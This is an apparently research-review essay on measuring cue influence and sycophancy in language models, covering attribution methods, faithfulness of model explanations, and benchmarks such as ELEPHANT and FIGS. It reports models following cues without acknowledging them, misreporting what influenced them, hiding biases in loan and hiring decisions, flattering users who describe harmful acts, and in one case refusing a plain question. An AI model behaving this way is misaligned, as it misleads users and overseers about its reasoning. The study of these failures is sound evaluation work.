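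A *Shapley value* is the effect of adding one part of the prompt, averaged over every possible order of adding the parts. Calculating it exactly requires a score for every combination of parts, or 1,024 calls for ten sentences. *Gradient* methods calculate how sensitive the reply's log-probability is to tiny changes in the numbers that represent each input token. They can cover the whole prompt in one forward and one backward pass through the model. However, Cohen-Wang and colleagues' gradient baseline uses only the size of this sensitivity, so it doesn't show whether the cue made the reply more or less likely. The effect of a tiny change may also be a poor predictor of the effect of deleting a sentence.

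| Method | Model calls for n parts | What the evaluator needs |
|---|---|---|
| Limits from answer rates | Many replies to two prompts | Text of the replies |
| Coupled sampling | One replay per reply | Control of the sampler |
| Leave-one-out | n + 1 | Probabilities of a given reply |
| Linear fit to random deletions | Chosen by the evaluator, such as 32 | Probabilities of a given reply |
| Exact Shapley values | 2ⁿ | Probabilities of a given reply |
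| Gradients | One forward and one backward pass | The model's weights |

Reconstructing lost random numbers also requires the probability of every possible token at every step. Evaluators can easily get these probabilities when they run a model on their own computers, but often can't when they use a company's online service. A user who received the bakery advice from a service that doesn't provide them would have to rerun the prompt instead.

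Deleting the cue also shortens the prompt and may break its flow, and either change could affect the score. As with the matched paraphrases of Yang and colleagues, an evaluator should compare the score with the effect of deleting a harmless sentence of similar length. In *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026) avoid shortening the prompt by averaging the reply's probability over every token that could have stood in the same place, weighted by how well each fits the surrounding text. However, their score covers only one token at a time, and a cue such as "my gut says yes" has several.

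### A likelier text and different advice

A high leave-one-out score shows that the cue made this text more likely, but the advice might have been the same without it. For the exact text of a reply with a score of 6, Tian and Pearl's lower limit on the probability of necessity is 1 − 1/403, or about 99.8%, so the model would almost certainly have written something else without the cue. But if the reply opens with "It's great that your gut says yes" and then recommends a market stall, the model might well have recommended the stall anyway, with different wording.

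A cue can also have an effect that matters to the user but raises the score only slightly. Suppose the cue raises endorsement from 40% to 60% by making every endorsing reply 1.5 times as likely. Each of these replies then has a score of log 1.5, or about 0.41. An echoed phrase that doesn't matter to the user could easily add several points, which may make the change in endorsement hard to see. *A fine-grained look at causal effects in causal spaces* (2025) observes that causal questions about language models are typically about higher-level properties of the text, such as its topic or style, rather than individual tokens.

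The evaluator has to generate new replies to find out whether the advice would differ without the cue. *Context Attribution with Multi-Armed Bandit Optimization* (2025) measures both how far the original reply's probability falls when part of the context is deleted and how much the meaning changes when the reply is regenerated.

In *Necessary or Sufficient?*, Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026) only regenerate answers, so they don't need probabilities. They had eight models choose financial advisors for invented clients, then changed one fact about a client and asked again three times at temperature zero. A fact's *necessity* score is how often the choice changed. Its *sufficiency* score is how often the choice stayed the same when they kept that fact and masked all the others. Among the three facts that a model named as most influential, the necessity and sufficiency rankings correlated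 only weakly (0.18 to 0.35, depending on the model). The necessity score also depended on the kind of edit. On two Claude models, it averaged 0.615 when they replaced the top-ranked fact with a very different one and 0.531 when they marked it as unknown.

An evaluator could do the same for the bakery by rerunning the prompt without the remark and having a judge label each new reply. At temperature zero, one rerun shows whether the advice changes. At higher temperatures, reruns give only endorsement rates, so the evaluator can again only put the probability that the remark caused the advice within a range, such as one third to one.

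### Repeated cues, interactions and early sentences

A user may express the same gut feeling twice, for example by starting with "my gut says yes" and ending with "I just have a good feeling about this". Suppose either sentence alone raises the reply's log-probability by 2, and the two together also raise it by 2. Deleting just one sentence then leaves the log-probability unchanged, because the other still raises it by 2.

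Alternatively, the cue may work only in combination. "My gut says yes" might have no effect by itself, and neither might "my gut has never been wrong", but together they might raise the log-probability by 2. The methods score each sentence as follows:

| Score for each sentence | Same cue stated twice | Effect only in combination |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0 | 2 |
| Effect of adding it alone | 2 | 0 |
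| Shapley value | 1 | 1 |
| Linear fit to random deletions | 1 | 1 |

Leave-one-out completely fails to detect the repeated cue. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) describes a rule for inferring a statement's source from leave-one-out scores. If no part of the context has a positive score, the rule attributes the statement to the model's own knowledge. Applied to the repeated gut feeling, the rule would classify the encouragement as the model's own view.

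Shapley values and the linear fit detect the cue in both situations, but they give the same scores whether deleting just one of the two sentences would leave the reply just as likely or remove the whole effect. The evaluator can tell these cases apart with four calls, by scoring the reply with neither sentence, with each one alone and with both. An evaluator who only wants to know the influence of the gut feeling can more simply delete every mention of it at once. Sometimes the effects of two sentences just add up. In an example from Cohen-Wang and colleagues, removing the two sentences mainly responsible for a reply about Antarctica had roughly the sum of the effects of removing each one alone.

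Earlier parts of a reply can also hide the cue's influence on later parts. Suppose the reply is, "Your instincts are a real strength. Hand in your notice this month." Cohen-Wang and colleagues' method can score a single statement, given the prompt and the reply so far. The first sentence might score 4 and the second only 0.1, which would suggest that the gut feeling hardly affected the recommendation. But the second score is calculated with the praise already in the reply. Without the cue, the model might rarely have praised the user's instincts, and without that praise it might not have told them to resign.

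To check this, the evaluator can remove the cue and generate two sets of replies, one from scratch and one that must start with the sentence about instincts. If the model rarely recommends resigning in the first set but often does in the second, the opening sentence is enough to make that recommendation more likely, even without the cue.

*Legibility is Not Interpretability* used a related method on its posts from "Am I the Asshole?", resampling the rest of a response from each step of its reasoning and measuring how often it reached the original verdict. Without a cue, 58% of responses from the small model Qwen3-1.7B contained a step that clearly changed the probability of that verdict. With the cue in the poster's favor, only 15% did, and the model gave the verdict the cue favored 95% of the time, up from 37%. In most of the cued responses, the cue seems to have settled the verdict before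 the reasoning began, so an evaluator would usually have found no sentence in the text that changed the outcome.

### Testing the scores against regenerated answers

Researchers often check deletion scores by making more deletions. For example, Cohen-Wang and colleagues remove the highest-scoring parts and measure how far the reply's probability falls. They acknowledge that no method can beat leave-one-out on this test when only one part is removed, because leave-one-out already measures that fall.

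In a more independent test, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026, *Cited but Unused*) gave models passages containing the answer to a factual question, then replaced that answer with a false one and asked again. A model that repeated the false answer had relied on the passages, while one that kept the original answer had relied on memory. Across six open models with 0.5 to 14.8 billion parameters, 1.2% to 15.7% of the claims came from memory.

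They then checked whether attribution scores could separate the two kinds of claim, using a measure on which guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. Leave-one-out scored between 0.541 and 0.667, depending on the model. Comparing the probability of the disputed word with and without all the passages worked better, averaging 0.79. The same comparison over the whole sentence averaged only 0.67. For the bakery, this suggests scoring the words that state the recommendation instead of the whole reply.

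One weakness of the test is that its labels depend partly on how implausible the edit is. For one model, the share of claims labeled as coming from memory rose from 4.6% to 16.3% as the false dates moved further from the true ones. Another weakness is that the largest model detected many of the edits. In about a quarter of its records, it gave both the false answer and the one from memory, with a note that the source seemed wrong.

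Abbas and colleagues conclude that even their best method measures what a model had already learned, not what it used to produce its answer. A model that has already learned a date will give it a high probability without the passage, even if it copied the date from the passage this time. Similarly, a model that tends to encourage bakers may give the same advice without the gut feeling in the prompt, even if the gut feeling influenced its original reply. This distinction matters to someone studying how the model produces its advice, but not to a user who only wants to know whether they would have received the same advice anyway.

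## Whether the model's own explanation reveals the cue

Evaluators could trace a reply to a cue much more easily if the model reported what had influenced it. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a user can ask any model to explain its advice. An *acknowledgement* is a statement, in the reasoning or the answer, that the cue affected the reply. Before relying on an acknowledgement, an evaluator has to check separately whether the text mentions the cue, whether it attributes the reply to the cue, and whether the cue changed the reply.

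### Mention, claim and influence

A model may mention a cue, say that the cue affected its answer, or actually be affected by it. A model that says a cue affected its answer will nearly always mention the cue, but otherwise each of these can happen without the others. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) had seven models decide on loan applications. Grok 4.1 Fast sometimes mentioned an applicant's background but dismissed it, in one case as "noted but irrelevant to financial underwriting". Such an explanation mentions the background without saying it affected the decision, and it doesn't show whether it did.

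Models often follow a cue without acknowledging it. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) describes a test in which four models answered multiple-choice questions after reading a remark that favoured a particular wrong option, for instance that a domain expert had chosen it. The remark made them choose that option 64 to 68 percentage points more often. When asked afterwards to explain their answers, three of the models credited the remark in at most 1.8% of items and the fourth in 6.4%.

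Models also claim influence that didn't occur. In *Did the Model Use That?*, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) gave eleven leading models short factual questions with a user's suggested answer, and told them to end each reply by naming any information they had relied on. They then asked each question four more times without the suggestion. Regardless of whether the answer was correct, they counted the suggestion as influential if the model had adopted it but gave the same answer in at most one rerun, and as non-influential if the model had answered differently or gave the suggested answer in at least three reruns.

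For nine of the eleven models, explanations credited the suggestion in only 1% to 31% of the cases where it influenced the answer. GPT-5 mini's explanations credited it in 71% of those cases, but also in 65% of the cases where it had no influence, so its acknowledgements were almost useless as evidence of influence. GPT-5.5's explanations were somewhat more informative, crediting the suggestion in 55% of the cases where it had influence and 23% of those where it had none.

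A model may also acknowledge a cue in its reasoning but not in the final answer the user sees. Zhou and colleagues trained the small model Qwen3-8B to admit in its reasoning when a cue had influenced it. They averaged its accuracy on cases where the cue had influenced the answer and cases where it had not, so guessing would score 0.50. The model scored 0.74 in its reasoning and 0.50 in its final answer. Training the final statement directly, with labels from reruns with and without the cue, raised its score from 0.49 to 0.86. Training can therefore make acknowledgements informative, but the researchers needed the comparison with and without the cue to produce the labels and check the result. They leave open-ended answers as the next test, because someone would first have to work out which answer each cue supports.

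### Stated and implied preferences

Gema and colleagues studied whether models acknowledge cues when answering questions with no correct answer. Their test, FACE-Eval, contains 5,000 samples with a cue and 100 without. The cues express opposed preferences on five axes: liberal or conservative, utilitarian or deontological (judging acts by their results or by moral rules), egalitarian or elitist, skeptical or deferential, and expert or novice. The model receives each preference either in the user's message or through a tool that returns data such as the user's emails. The preference is either summarized plainly or left for the model to infer from raw material.

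The researchers tested 15 models with published weights. Claude Haiku 4.5 judged each piece of reasoning without seeing the answer, and each answer without seeing the reasoning, so an admission in one couldn't affect its verdict on the other. The results consist of three rates:

- The *cue-following rate* is the share of counted answers that take the side the cue favors.
- The *verbalized commitment rate* is the share of those cue-following answers whose reasoning includes a decision to adapt to the user's preference. Merely mentioning the preference isn't enough.
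- The *unverbalized adoption rate* is the share of all counted answers that follow the cue without such a decision in the reasoning. It equals the cue-following rate × (1 − the verbalized commitment rate).

If 50 of 100 counted answers take the cued side, and 30 of those 50 include a stated decision to adapt, then the rate of cued-side answers is 0.50 and the rate of stated adaptation among them is 0.60. The other 20 cued-side answers make up 0.20 of all counted answers.

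A second judge, GPT-5.6-Luna, agreed with the first reasonably well. Their agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.751 on stated decisions and 0.767 on unverbalized adoption, where 1 is perfect agreement. GPT-5.6-Luna found more stated decisions than the first judge did for every model, so comparisons between conditions are more reliable than the rates themselves. Both judges knew which side the cue favored, which could have biased them in the same way, and their agreement can't rule this out.

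All 15 models were less likely to state a decision to adapt when the preference was implied, and also when it came through a tool. The rate was 8 to 77 percentage points lower when the preference came through a tool than when it was in the user's message. Qwen 3.5-9B stated the decision in at least 83% of cue-following answers when the preference was in the user's message, whatever its source. When it came through a tool, the rate fell from 87% for a profile summary to 10% for raw emails. Implied preferences are harder to read, but that explains only part of the lower rate. Eleven of the models rated how clear each cue was, and at equal clarity the rate was still 13 to 14 percentage points higher for plain summaries than for implied preferences.

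Acknowledgement can also change while cue-following stays nearly the same. When the user's message stated preferences plainly, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b said it would adapt to them in 15% of cue-following answers at its lowest reasoning setting and 82% at its highest, but its cue-following rate hardly changed. An evaluator who measured influence by acknowledgement would have concluded that the preferences mattered far more at the highest setting. Some of the increase may come from the measurement, because longer reasoning gives the judge more text in which to find such a statement.

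### What the cue-following rate shows

The pooled cue-following rate of 0.43 to 0.58 can't show that the cues influenced the answers, because chance matches alone could produce a rate of up to about half. Gema and colleagues use the rate mainly to check that there were enough cue-following answers to study, and it is adequate for that.

Their later breakdown by side shows differences that the average obscures. With a summary written into the user's message, every model followed egalitarian cues more often than elitist ones, by 35 to 69 percentage points, and expert cues more often than novice ones, by 42 to 72 points. Thirteen models followed liberal cues more often than conservative ones. A model with a fixed opinion would produce gaps like these even if the cues had no influence on it. If it took the egalitarian side 75% of the time whatever the user preferred, it would "follow" egalitarian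 cues 75% of the time and elitist cues 25% of the time, for an average of 50%. Gema and colleagues point out another innocent explanation for the expertise gap, which is that a careful adviser should hedge more with a novice.

An evaluator can measure influence by subtracting the share of answers that take the opposite side from the share that follow the cue. At a cue-following rate of 43%, the result depends heavily on how many answers are balanced, because the judge's instructions count a balanced answer as not following. If none were balanced, 57% would take the opposite side, and the cues would have pushed answers away from the user by 14 points, which would be strange. If 30% of all answers were balanced, 27% would take the opposite side, and the cues would have pulled answers toward the user by 16 points.

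Answers that match the cue by chance also affect the comparison of acknowledgement rates. Suppose an honest model says it decided to adapt to the cue whenever the cue determines its answer, and never otherwise. A preference in the user's message determines 40 of 100 answers, and a preference from a tool determines 10 of 100. In each case, the remaining answers split evenly between the two sides.

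| | User's message | Tool |
|---|---|---|
| Answers the cue determined | 40 | 10 |
| Other answers that match the cue | 30 | 45 |
| Cue-following rate | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| Verbalized commitment rate | 0.57 | 0.18 |
| Unverbalized adoption rate | 0.30 | 0.45 |

This model conceals nothing, but its unverbalized adoption is higher for the tool only because the tool's cues are weaker. The same effect could explain some of the difference that Gema and colleagues found, since the pooled cue-following rate was lowest for implied preferences from a tool. It can't easily explain the change in gpt-oss-120b, whose stated decisions rose more than fivefold while its cue-following rate stayed steady.

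Comparing opposed cues within a single scenario reveals more. In the Afghan refugee scenario, the user plans to speak at a town hall and asks which arguments to mention. Without a cue, gpt-oss-120b refused to answer. When a tool returned past messages sympathetic to refugees, the model wrote arguments for accepting them and ended with a call to vote yes. When the messages were conservative, it stressed the cost to the county. Both times, the model described the task in its reasoning as giving balanced arguments. It seems to have been influenced by the messages without acknowledging it, although with only one reply to each version, the difference could be due to chance. The influence may not be a fault, because someone preparing a speech presumably wants arguments for their own side.

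### Leaving answers out of the count

FACE-Eval counts only cued answers that take a stance when the matching answer without the cue did not. Checking one uncued answer is an imperfect way to exclude cases where the model already had a firm view, because a model that takes a stance half the time regardless of the cue will often pass the check by chance. Requiring the cued answer to take a stance can also bias a comparison, because the cue may affect which answers take one.

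Suppose 100 replies to each version of the bakery question divide as follows:

| | Go ahead | Don't | Balanced | "Go ahead" among replies with a stance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral prompt | 30 | 30 | 40 | 50% |
| "My gut says yes" | 30 | 10 | 60 | 75% |

The cue turned 20 warnings into balanced replies but produced no additional encouragement. An evaluator who dropped the balanced replies would nevertheless report a 25-point rise in encouragement.

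Pan and Pan (2026), in *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation*, give a formula for the error that such a filter introduces. Let A be 1 if a reply has the feature of interest and 0 otherwise, and let C be 1 if the evaluator keeps the reply. Then

rate among kept replies − rate among all replies = Cov(A, C) / P(C = 1),

where the covariance, Cov(A, C), is the average of A × C minus the product of the two averages. For the neutral prompt this is (0.30 − 0.30 × 0.60) / 0.60 = 0.20, and for the cued prompt it is (0.30 − 0.30 × 0.40) / 0.40 = 0.45. The filter adds 20 points to one rate and 45 to the other, and the difference is the false 25-point rise.

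Pan and Pan applied the formula to a filter that keeps only correct answers. They changed a step in arithmetic problems and checked whether the model's answer changed as it should. GLM-5.3's answer changed correctly on 50.7% of all 1,000 problems and on 58.1% of those it had originally solved. The size of that gap is specific to arithmetic, but the formula holds for any filter because it is plain algebra. They recommend using all replies when the outcome is available for every one. For advice, that means reporting the shares of replies that encourage, discourage and stay balanced under each prompt.

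Measuring acknowledgement only among answers that follow the cue also filters the sample. This is less of a problem in the multiple-choice hint test, which typically keeps answers that switched to a wrong option, because few of those would match the hint by coincidence. When an opinion question has two sides, many of the kept answers may have been the same without the cue. The reruns that Zhou and colleagues used can separate out most of these.

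### Searching for unstated influences

Arcuschin and colleagues automated the search for influences, so the evaluator no longer needs to know which cue to look for. A language model reads 30 sample inputs, such as loan applications, and proposes features that might sway a decision. It then edits each input twice, once to emphasize the feature and once to remove or reverse it. Another model discards features whose edits change too much else in the input, which eliminated 42% of the candidates.

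The evaluator then runs McNemar's test, which uses only the pairs of inputs that got different decisions. Suppose 100 would-be bakers each ask for a yes or no, once with "my gut says yes" and once with "my gut says no". The model gives 70 of them the same answer both times, sides with the stated feeling both times for 22, and goes against it both times for 8. If the feeling had no effect, changes in either direction would be equally likely, and a split at least this uneven would occur about 1.6% of the time. The effect is (22 − 8) / 100, or 14 percentage points. Random changes in the answers tend to cancel out, so one reply per version is enough when there are many inputs.

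Arcuschin and colleagues report a feature as an unstated influence if it passes this test after correction for the number of features, and the model cites it as a reason in no more than 30% of the pairs where the decision changed. On 2,500 loan applications, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, and cited religion in 12.4% of the responses where its decision changed. QwQ-32B favored job applicants who spoke Spanish, though the job description didn't mention languages. Most effects in hiring were between 3 and 5 percentage points.

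The researchers tested the search on a model instructed to favor certain features, hiding some of these biases from its reasoning and stating others openly. The search found 85% of the hidden biases and correctly excluded all of the stated ones. The automated check for cited reasons agreed with people on 84% of a sample, and its mistakes tended to exclude real influences. The definition of "cited" can also exclude real influences, because it counts a feature as cited even when the model dismisses it as "not a factor". A model that called religion irrelevant but was influenced by it could therefore escape detection, even though its explanation would be more misleading than one that didn't mention religion.

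All three tasks (hiring, loans and university admissions) ended in a yes-or-no decision. For open-ended tasks, Arcuschin and colleagues suggest replacing that decision with another measurement of the reply, such as a judge's rating or a count of certain mentions. The pairs could stay the same. A blinded judge could rate how strongly each reply supports the bakery. An evaluator could then subtract the ratings within each pair and test whether the average difference is zero by repeatedly flipping the signs of the differences at random.

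Checking whether the model acknowledges the cue would be harder for advice than for decisions. With decisions, the evaluator can read just the pairs of replies in which the decision changed. But two pieces of advice nearly always differ slightly, even when the cue had no effect. Reading only the pairs with the largest differences would select many that differ by chance, so the evaluator would need several replies per version to find inputs with a repeatable shift. The model also has to acknowledge the specific change the cue caused. A model that writes "Since you feel good about this, I'll be upbeat" hasn't disclosed that it left out the warning about savings. The number of tests also grows with each feature of the reply that the evaluator measures.

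### Can reasoning be faithful without naming the cue?

A model's reasoning is unfaithful if it doesn't reflect how the model reached its answer. Zaman and Srivastava argue that leaving out a hint doesn't prove that the reasoning is unfaithful. A short text can't describe a model's whole computation, so the reasoning may be incomplete without being false. A reply that cites rent and savings may have depended on both, even if it also depended on another factor that it doesn't mention.

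Zaman and Srivastava argue that models often mention the hint if given more chances. They sampled 128 responses per question and estimated the probability that at least one of k hint-following responses would mention the hint. When the hint was a professor's opinion, this probability reached nearly 0.9 for Gemma-3-4b-it at k = 16, but stayed below 0.5 for two Llama models. For hints hidden in metadata or in a pattern of black squares, extra samples barely raised it. They take this contrast as evidence that the model uses the professor's opinion throughout but doesn't always mention it.

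The data do not fully support that conclusion. If each response independently had a 13% chance of naming the hint, the probability of at least one mention in 16 responses would be 1 − 0.87¹⁶, or about 0.89. A user who reads one response would still see no mention 87% of the time. The flat results for the other hints are also consistent with this calculation, since a chance close to zero stays small over 16 responses. In addition, only 36% of the mentions reported by the judge were real, and sampling more responses makes at least one false report more likely.

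Their other argument rests on an experiment. They took reasoning that the model had written with the hint present, but that never mentioned the hint, and attached it to the question without the hint. For reasoning written with the professor's hint, this made the hinted answer significantly more probable for all three small models on all three sets of questions, so the hint's influence passed partly through the written reasoning. But an argument for an option tends to make a model choose it, even if the model wrote the argument to justify a choice it had already made. The experiment therefore leaves open whether the reasoning describes what produced the original answer.

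An explanation that leaves out the cue is no more help in detecting its influence than a false one, though Zaman and Srivastava are right that the omission doesn't discredit the rest of the reasoning. Even a complete explanation might not show which part affected the answer. In the moral-judgement test in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, most cued responses had no step that clearly changed the likely verdict, even among steps that mentioned the cue. The same researchers asked language models to pick out the influential steps in solutions to mathematics problems from the text alone. The best model scored about a ninth of the highest score possible given the measurement noise.

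## Measuring sycophancy in open-ended answers

A sycophantic answer would have been different if the user had wanted to hear something else. To check for this, researchers have compared a model's answer with three reference points: its answer to a neutral prompt, its answer to a prompt with the opposite cue, and people's answers to the same question.

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) ran an early test in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. They asked models for feedback on the same text while varying whether the user claimed to like it. Apart from chance, any extra praise when the user claimed to like the text must have come from that remark, whatever the text's quality. Parikh (2026), in *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, credits the study with introducing the comparison between a model's cued answers and its own baseline.

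The choice of reference point can reverse the result. Suppose people endorse 40% of plans like the bakery, and two invented models endorse them at these rates:

| Invented model | Neutral | "Gut says yes" | "Gut says no" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encourages everyone | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Follows the user | 40% | 70% | 10% |

Compared with people, the model that encourages everyone looks 40 points too agreeable, although the user's gut feeling has no effect on its answers. The model that follows the user matches people on the neutral prompt. It would also match them in ordinary use if hopeful and doubtful users were equally common, because 70% and 10% average to 40%, even though it encourages hopeful users 60 points more often than doubtful ones.

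### Comparing models with people

*ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu et al., 2026) uses people as the reference point because users who want advice rarely state a belief that an evaluator could reverse. For example, someone who asks whether it was wrong to pretend to a girlfriend that they were broke probably wants reassurance but doesn't say so. The paper therefore defines *social sycophancy* as excessive protection of the user's *face*, the sociologist Erving Goffman's term for the self-image a person wants to maintain in front of others.

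The *ELEPHANT* benchmark measures three features of free-text replies. *Validation* means affirming the user's feelings or perspective, *indirectness* means hedging instead of giving clear guidance, and *framing* means accepting the user's assumptions without questioning them. GPT-4o classifies whether each feature is present. A model's score for a feature is its rate minus the rate in human replies to the same questions, so zero means the model shows the feature as often as people do.

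On 3,027 requests for advice, the 11 tested models validated the user in 72% of replies on average, compared with 22% for people. They avoided direct guidance in 84% of replies, compared with 21% for people, and accepted the user's framing in 88%, compared with 60%. The judge agreed with the majority of three human annotators at least 83% of the time on each feature, with a kappa of at least 0.65.

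*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) used a narrower measure, which was whether a reply explicitly endorses what the user did or plans to do. It tested 11 models on the same requests for advice, along with 2,000 posts from "Am I the Asshole?" in which readers had decided against the poster and 6,560 statements describing harmful or dishonest acts. Across the models, AI affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. This appears to mean percentage points, since the human rate on the forum posts was zero and a percentage increase from zero is undefined. The models endorsed the poster in 51% of the forum posts and the user in 47% of the harmful statements.

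On the requests for advice, people endorsed the user's action 39% of the time and models about 87% of the time, a difference of 48 points. But that rate counts only replies that explicitly took a position, which were 885 of the typical model's 3,027 replies. A model with these average figures would explicitly endorse the user's action in only about a quarter of all its replies. Dropping the other replies is a filter like the ones Pan and Pan analyze, and it could distort the comparison if people and models take a position on different questions. The preprint *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports that the result also holds when implicit endorsements are included.

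The *Science* study also tested how endorsement affects people, in three experiments with 2,405 participants. In one, Cheng and colleagues randomly assigned 800 people to discuss a real conflict from their lives with a model they had made either sycophantic or non-sycophantic. Those who got the sycophantic model rated themselves about one point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale, and were about half a point less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. Because the assignment was random, this is good evidence that endorsement changes how people see their own conflicts. The experiments don't address why models endorse users so much.

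A model may be equally encouraging to everyone, so a rate above the human one doesn't show that a cue changed its answer. The human rate also depends on who wrote the replies. They came from top-voted Reddit comments and professional advice columnists, and Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that these replies probably reflect American norms. Blunt comments may also get more votes than gentle ones. A friend giving advice in private might validate the user far more than 22% of the time without being sycophantic.

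Another problem is that the researchers chose forum posts whose readers had sided against the poster, so the human endorsement rate is zero. A model that disagreed with those readers could only disagree in the user's favor, which would look like sycophancy even if its reasons had nothing to do with the user. Chance disagreement would be unlikely to produce a rate of 51%, but a consistently lenient model could easily reach it.

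### Presenting both sides of a conflict

A model that excuses someone whom readers condemned may be flattering the user, or it may have different moral standards. To separate these explanations in *ELEPHANT*, Cheng and colleagues took 1,591 posts in which readers had sided with the poster, had GPT-4o rewrite each one from the other person's point of view, and asked models for a verdict on both versions. A model with lenient standards but a consistent view of the conflict should still excuse only one party.

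Suppose the baker's partner refuses to put their joint savings into the bakery. If the model tells the baker that the refusal is unfair, and tells the partner that it is fair, its verdict depends on who is asking. As with the identical proofs by Mike and Maria, at least one verdict must be wrong. For this reason, *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) describes such contradictory verdicts as the clearest of *ELEPHANT*'s signs of excessive accommodation.

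When the prompt allowed only "YTA" (you're the asshole) or "NTA" (not the asshole), the models told both parties that they were not in the wrong in 48% of pairs on average. The rate was 15% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini 1.5 Flash, 22% for GPT-5, and 68% for Llama-3-8B. In free-text answers, the models validated both parties in 60% of pairs, were indirect with both in 41%, and accepted both parties' framing in 76%.

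The free-text figures are weaker evidence of inconsistency. A model can express sympathy for two upset people and still judge that one of them behaved badly. Claude Sonnet 3.7 seems to have done this fairly often, since it validated both parties in 44% of pairs but excused both in only 15%.

Forced verdicts let a model indicate that nobody is at fault only by answering "NTA" twice. The two versions may also describe different events. *Measuring Moral Sycophancy Is Harder Than It Looks* (Wang, 2026), a five-week project, found that 52% of the rewritten posts had lost important details. If the rewrite leaves out the worst thing the person did, excusing them may be reasonable. Keeping only the faithful pairs lowered the measured sycophancy rate by 13 percentage points, though it remained substantial.

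One of *ELEPHANT*'s own results raises a more serious doubt about whether the models were deferring to the user. The researchers tested a possible remedy for sycophancy by rewriting the prompts in the third person, so that the user was no longer a party to the conflict. GPT-4o then excused both parties in 35% of pairs instead of 40%, Llama-3-8B in 64% instead of 68%, and Llama-3.3-70B in 68% instead of 67%. These rates should have fallen much further if the models had been deferring to the user. These three models may excuse both parties mostly because each prompt gives one person's version of events, whoever that person is. The models may also have still taken the person in the story to be the user, since the researchers noticed some models answering third-person questions with "you".

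The both-sides test therefore comes closer to showing influence than a comparison with people does, but it changes the user's identity and the one-sided account together. The disputes in Christian and Mazor's study avoid this problem because every version contains both accounts.

### Does warmth count as sycophancy?

Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026), in *FIGS*, object that *ELEPHANT* counts ordinary kindness as sycophancy. A reply that begins "protecting a newborn during flu season is stressful" and then tells the parent they are being unfair to the grandparents validates the parent, and so does a reply that only flatters the parent. Pulipaka and colleagues worry that developers who try to lower sycophancy scores will produce models that are accurate but cold.

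They tested the objection by having GPT-5.6-Luna write replies and applying *ELEPHANT*'s three scorers to them. For each of 50 prompts, the model wrote two replies with the same warm opening and reasoning. One reached the conclusion that the facts supported, and the other agreed with the user regardless. The validation scorer flagged 100% of the well-founded replies and 96% of the flattering ones. The framing scorer distinguished them much better, flagging 10% of the well-founded replies and 88% of the flattering ones.

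The researchers then had the model answer the same prompts in six styles. In five of them, it was supposed to reach the well-founded conclusion, so a test of sycophancy should flag only the style in the last row of this table.

| Style of reply | Validation | Framing | *FIGS* judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm | 94% | 70% | 6% |
| Cold | 8% | 76% | 10% |
| Direct advice | 18% | 80% | 10% |
| Gentle suggestions | 52% | 84% | 0% |
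| Works within the user's goal | 42% | 96% | 10% |
| Flattering agreement | 100% | 96% | 82% |

The validation result is unsurprising, since the scorer is meant to detect acknowledgement of feelings and both replies in each pair had the same warm opening. The framing result is more damaging because framing was the only score that had separated good advice from flattery, and here it flagged at least 70% of the replies in every style. However, a model wrote all these replies to specification, so they show that the scorers can make these errors but don't measure how often they occur on ordinary replies.

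Finally, Pulipaka and colleagues had the model write 200 replies with no sympathy, no hedging and a challenge to the user's premise wherever possible. *ELEPHANT*'s validation scorer flagged 2.5% of these replies, its indirectness scorer flagged none and its framing scorer flagged 19%. Pulipaka and colleagues describe this result as close to the best possible score. The *FIGS* judge rated only 6.5% of the replies as sycophantic but 56.5% as failing to respond adequately to what the user had shared.

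That description leaves out the subtraction of the human rate. On *ELEPHANT*'s requests for advice, people validate the user 22% of the time, so a model that did so 2.5% of the time would score about −0.20. Cheng and colleagues treat scores closer to zero as better, so they would count such a model as too cold. They say that the right amount of affirmation depends on the context, but they defend measuring it because a user can't tell from one reply whether a model affirms everyone. The human rate is useful because it shows roughly how much warmth is normal. But a model could match that rate while comforting the wrong people, and subtracting averages wouldn't reveal it.

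The *Science* study supports separating warmth from endorsement. In one of its experiments, 804 people read replies that varied in both. Endorsement made them feel more in the right, while a warm, human-like style had no significant effect on that feeling or on their willingness to make amends. An evaluator worried about these harms should therefore use a measure of endorsement that doesn't rise with warm wording alone.

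### Scoring a conversation against written rules

*FIGS* is also a benchmark. A language model plays a user who sends five messages and gradually presses for a preferred answer. A judge reads the whole conversation and scores it separately for sycophancy and for whether the tested model acknowledged the user's feelings and choices appropriately. The tested model succeeds if it keeps its position when the user merely insists, or changes it when the user supplies good evidence.

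Pulipaka and colleagues tested eight recent models on 390 conversations designed to provoke sycophancy. Failure rates ranged from 26.2% for Grok 4.6 to 64.4% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Of the failures the judge cited, 94% came after the model's first reply, so a single-message test would have missed them. An instruction to prioritize accuracy cut Gemini's failure rate to 7.4%. But on a separate set of 110 conversations, the same instruction raised Gemini's rate of cold or careless replies from 5.5% to 41.8%.

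Any test that compares a model with its own earlier answer should distinguish between a user's insistence and new evidence. SYCON Bench, an older benchmark, counts how often a model abandons its position under repeated disagreement. Pulipaka and colleagues applied its scoring to 55 conversations in which the user produced valid new evidence. The scoring recorded the model as changing sides in 25 of them, but the *FIGS* judge found nothing wrong with 14 of those 25.

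*FIGS* doesn't include a matched conversation in which the user asks the same things without pressing. Instead, one judge scores the answers against a set of written rules. The judge agreed with human labels about as well as people agreed with each other, but its scores can't rule out that a model might have drifted to the same position in a long conversation with a neutral user. The failure rates also overstate what ordinary users would see, because the researchers built two versions of each scenario and, when DeepSeek V4.1 Flash failed only one of them, kept that one. That model is also one of the eight tested, so this selection may have raised its failure rate in particular.

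### One-word answers and no judge

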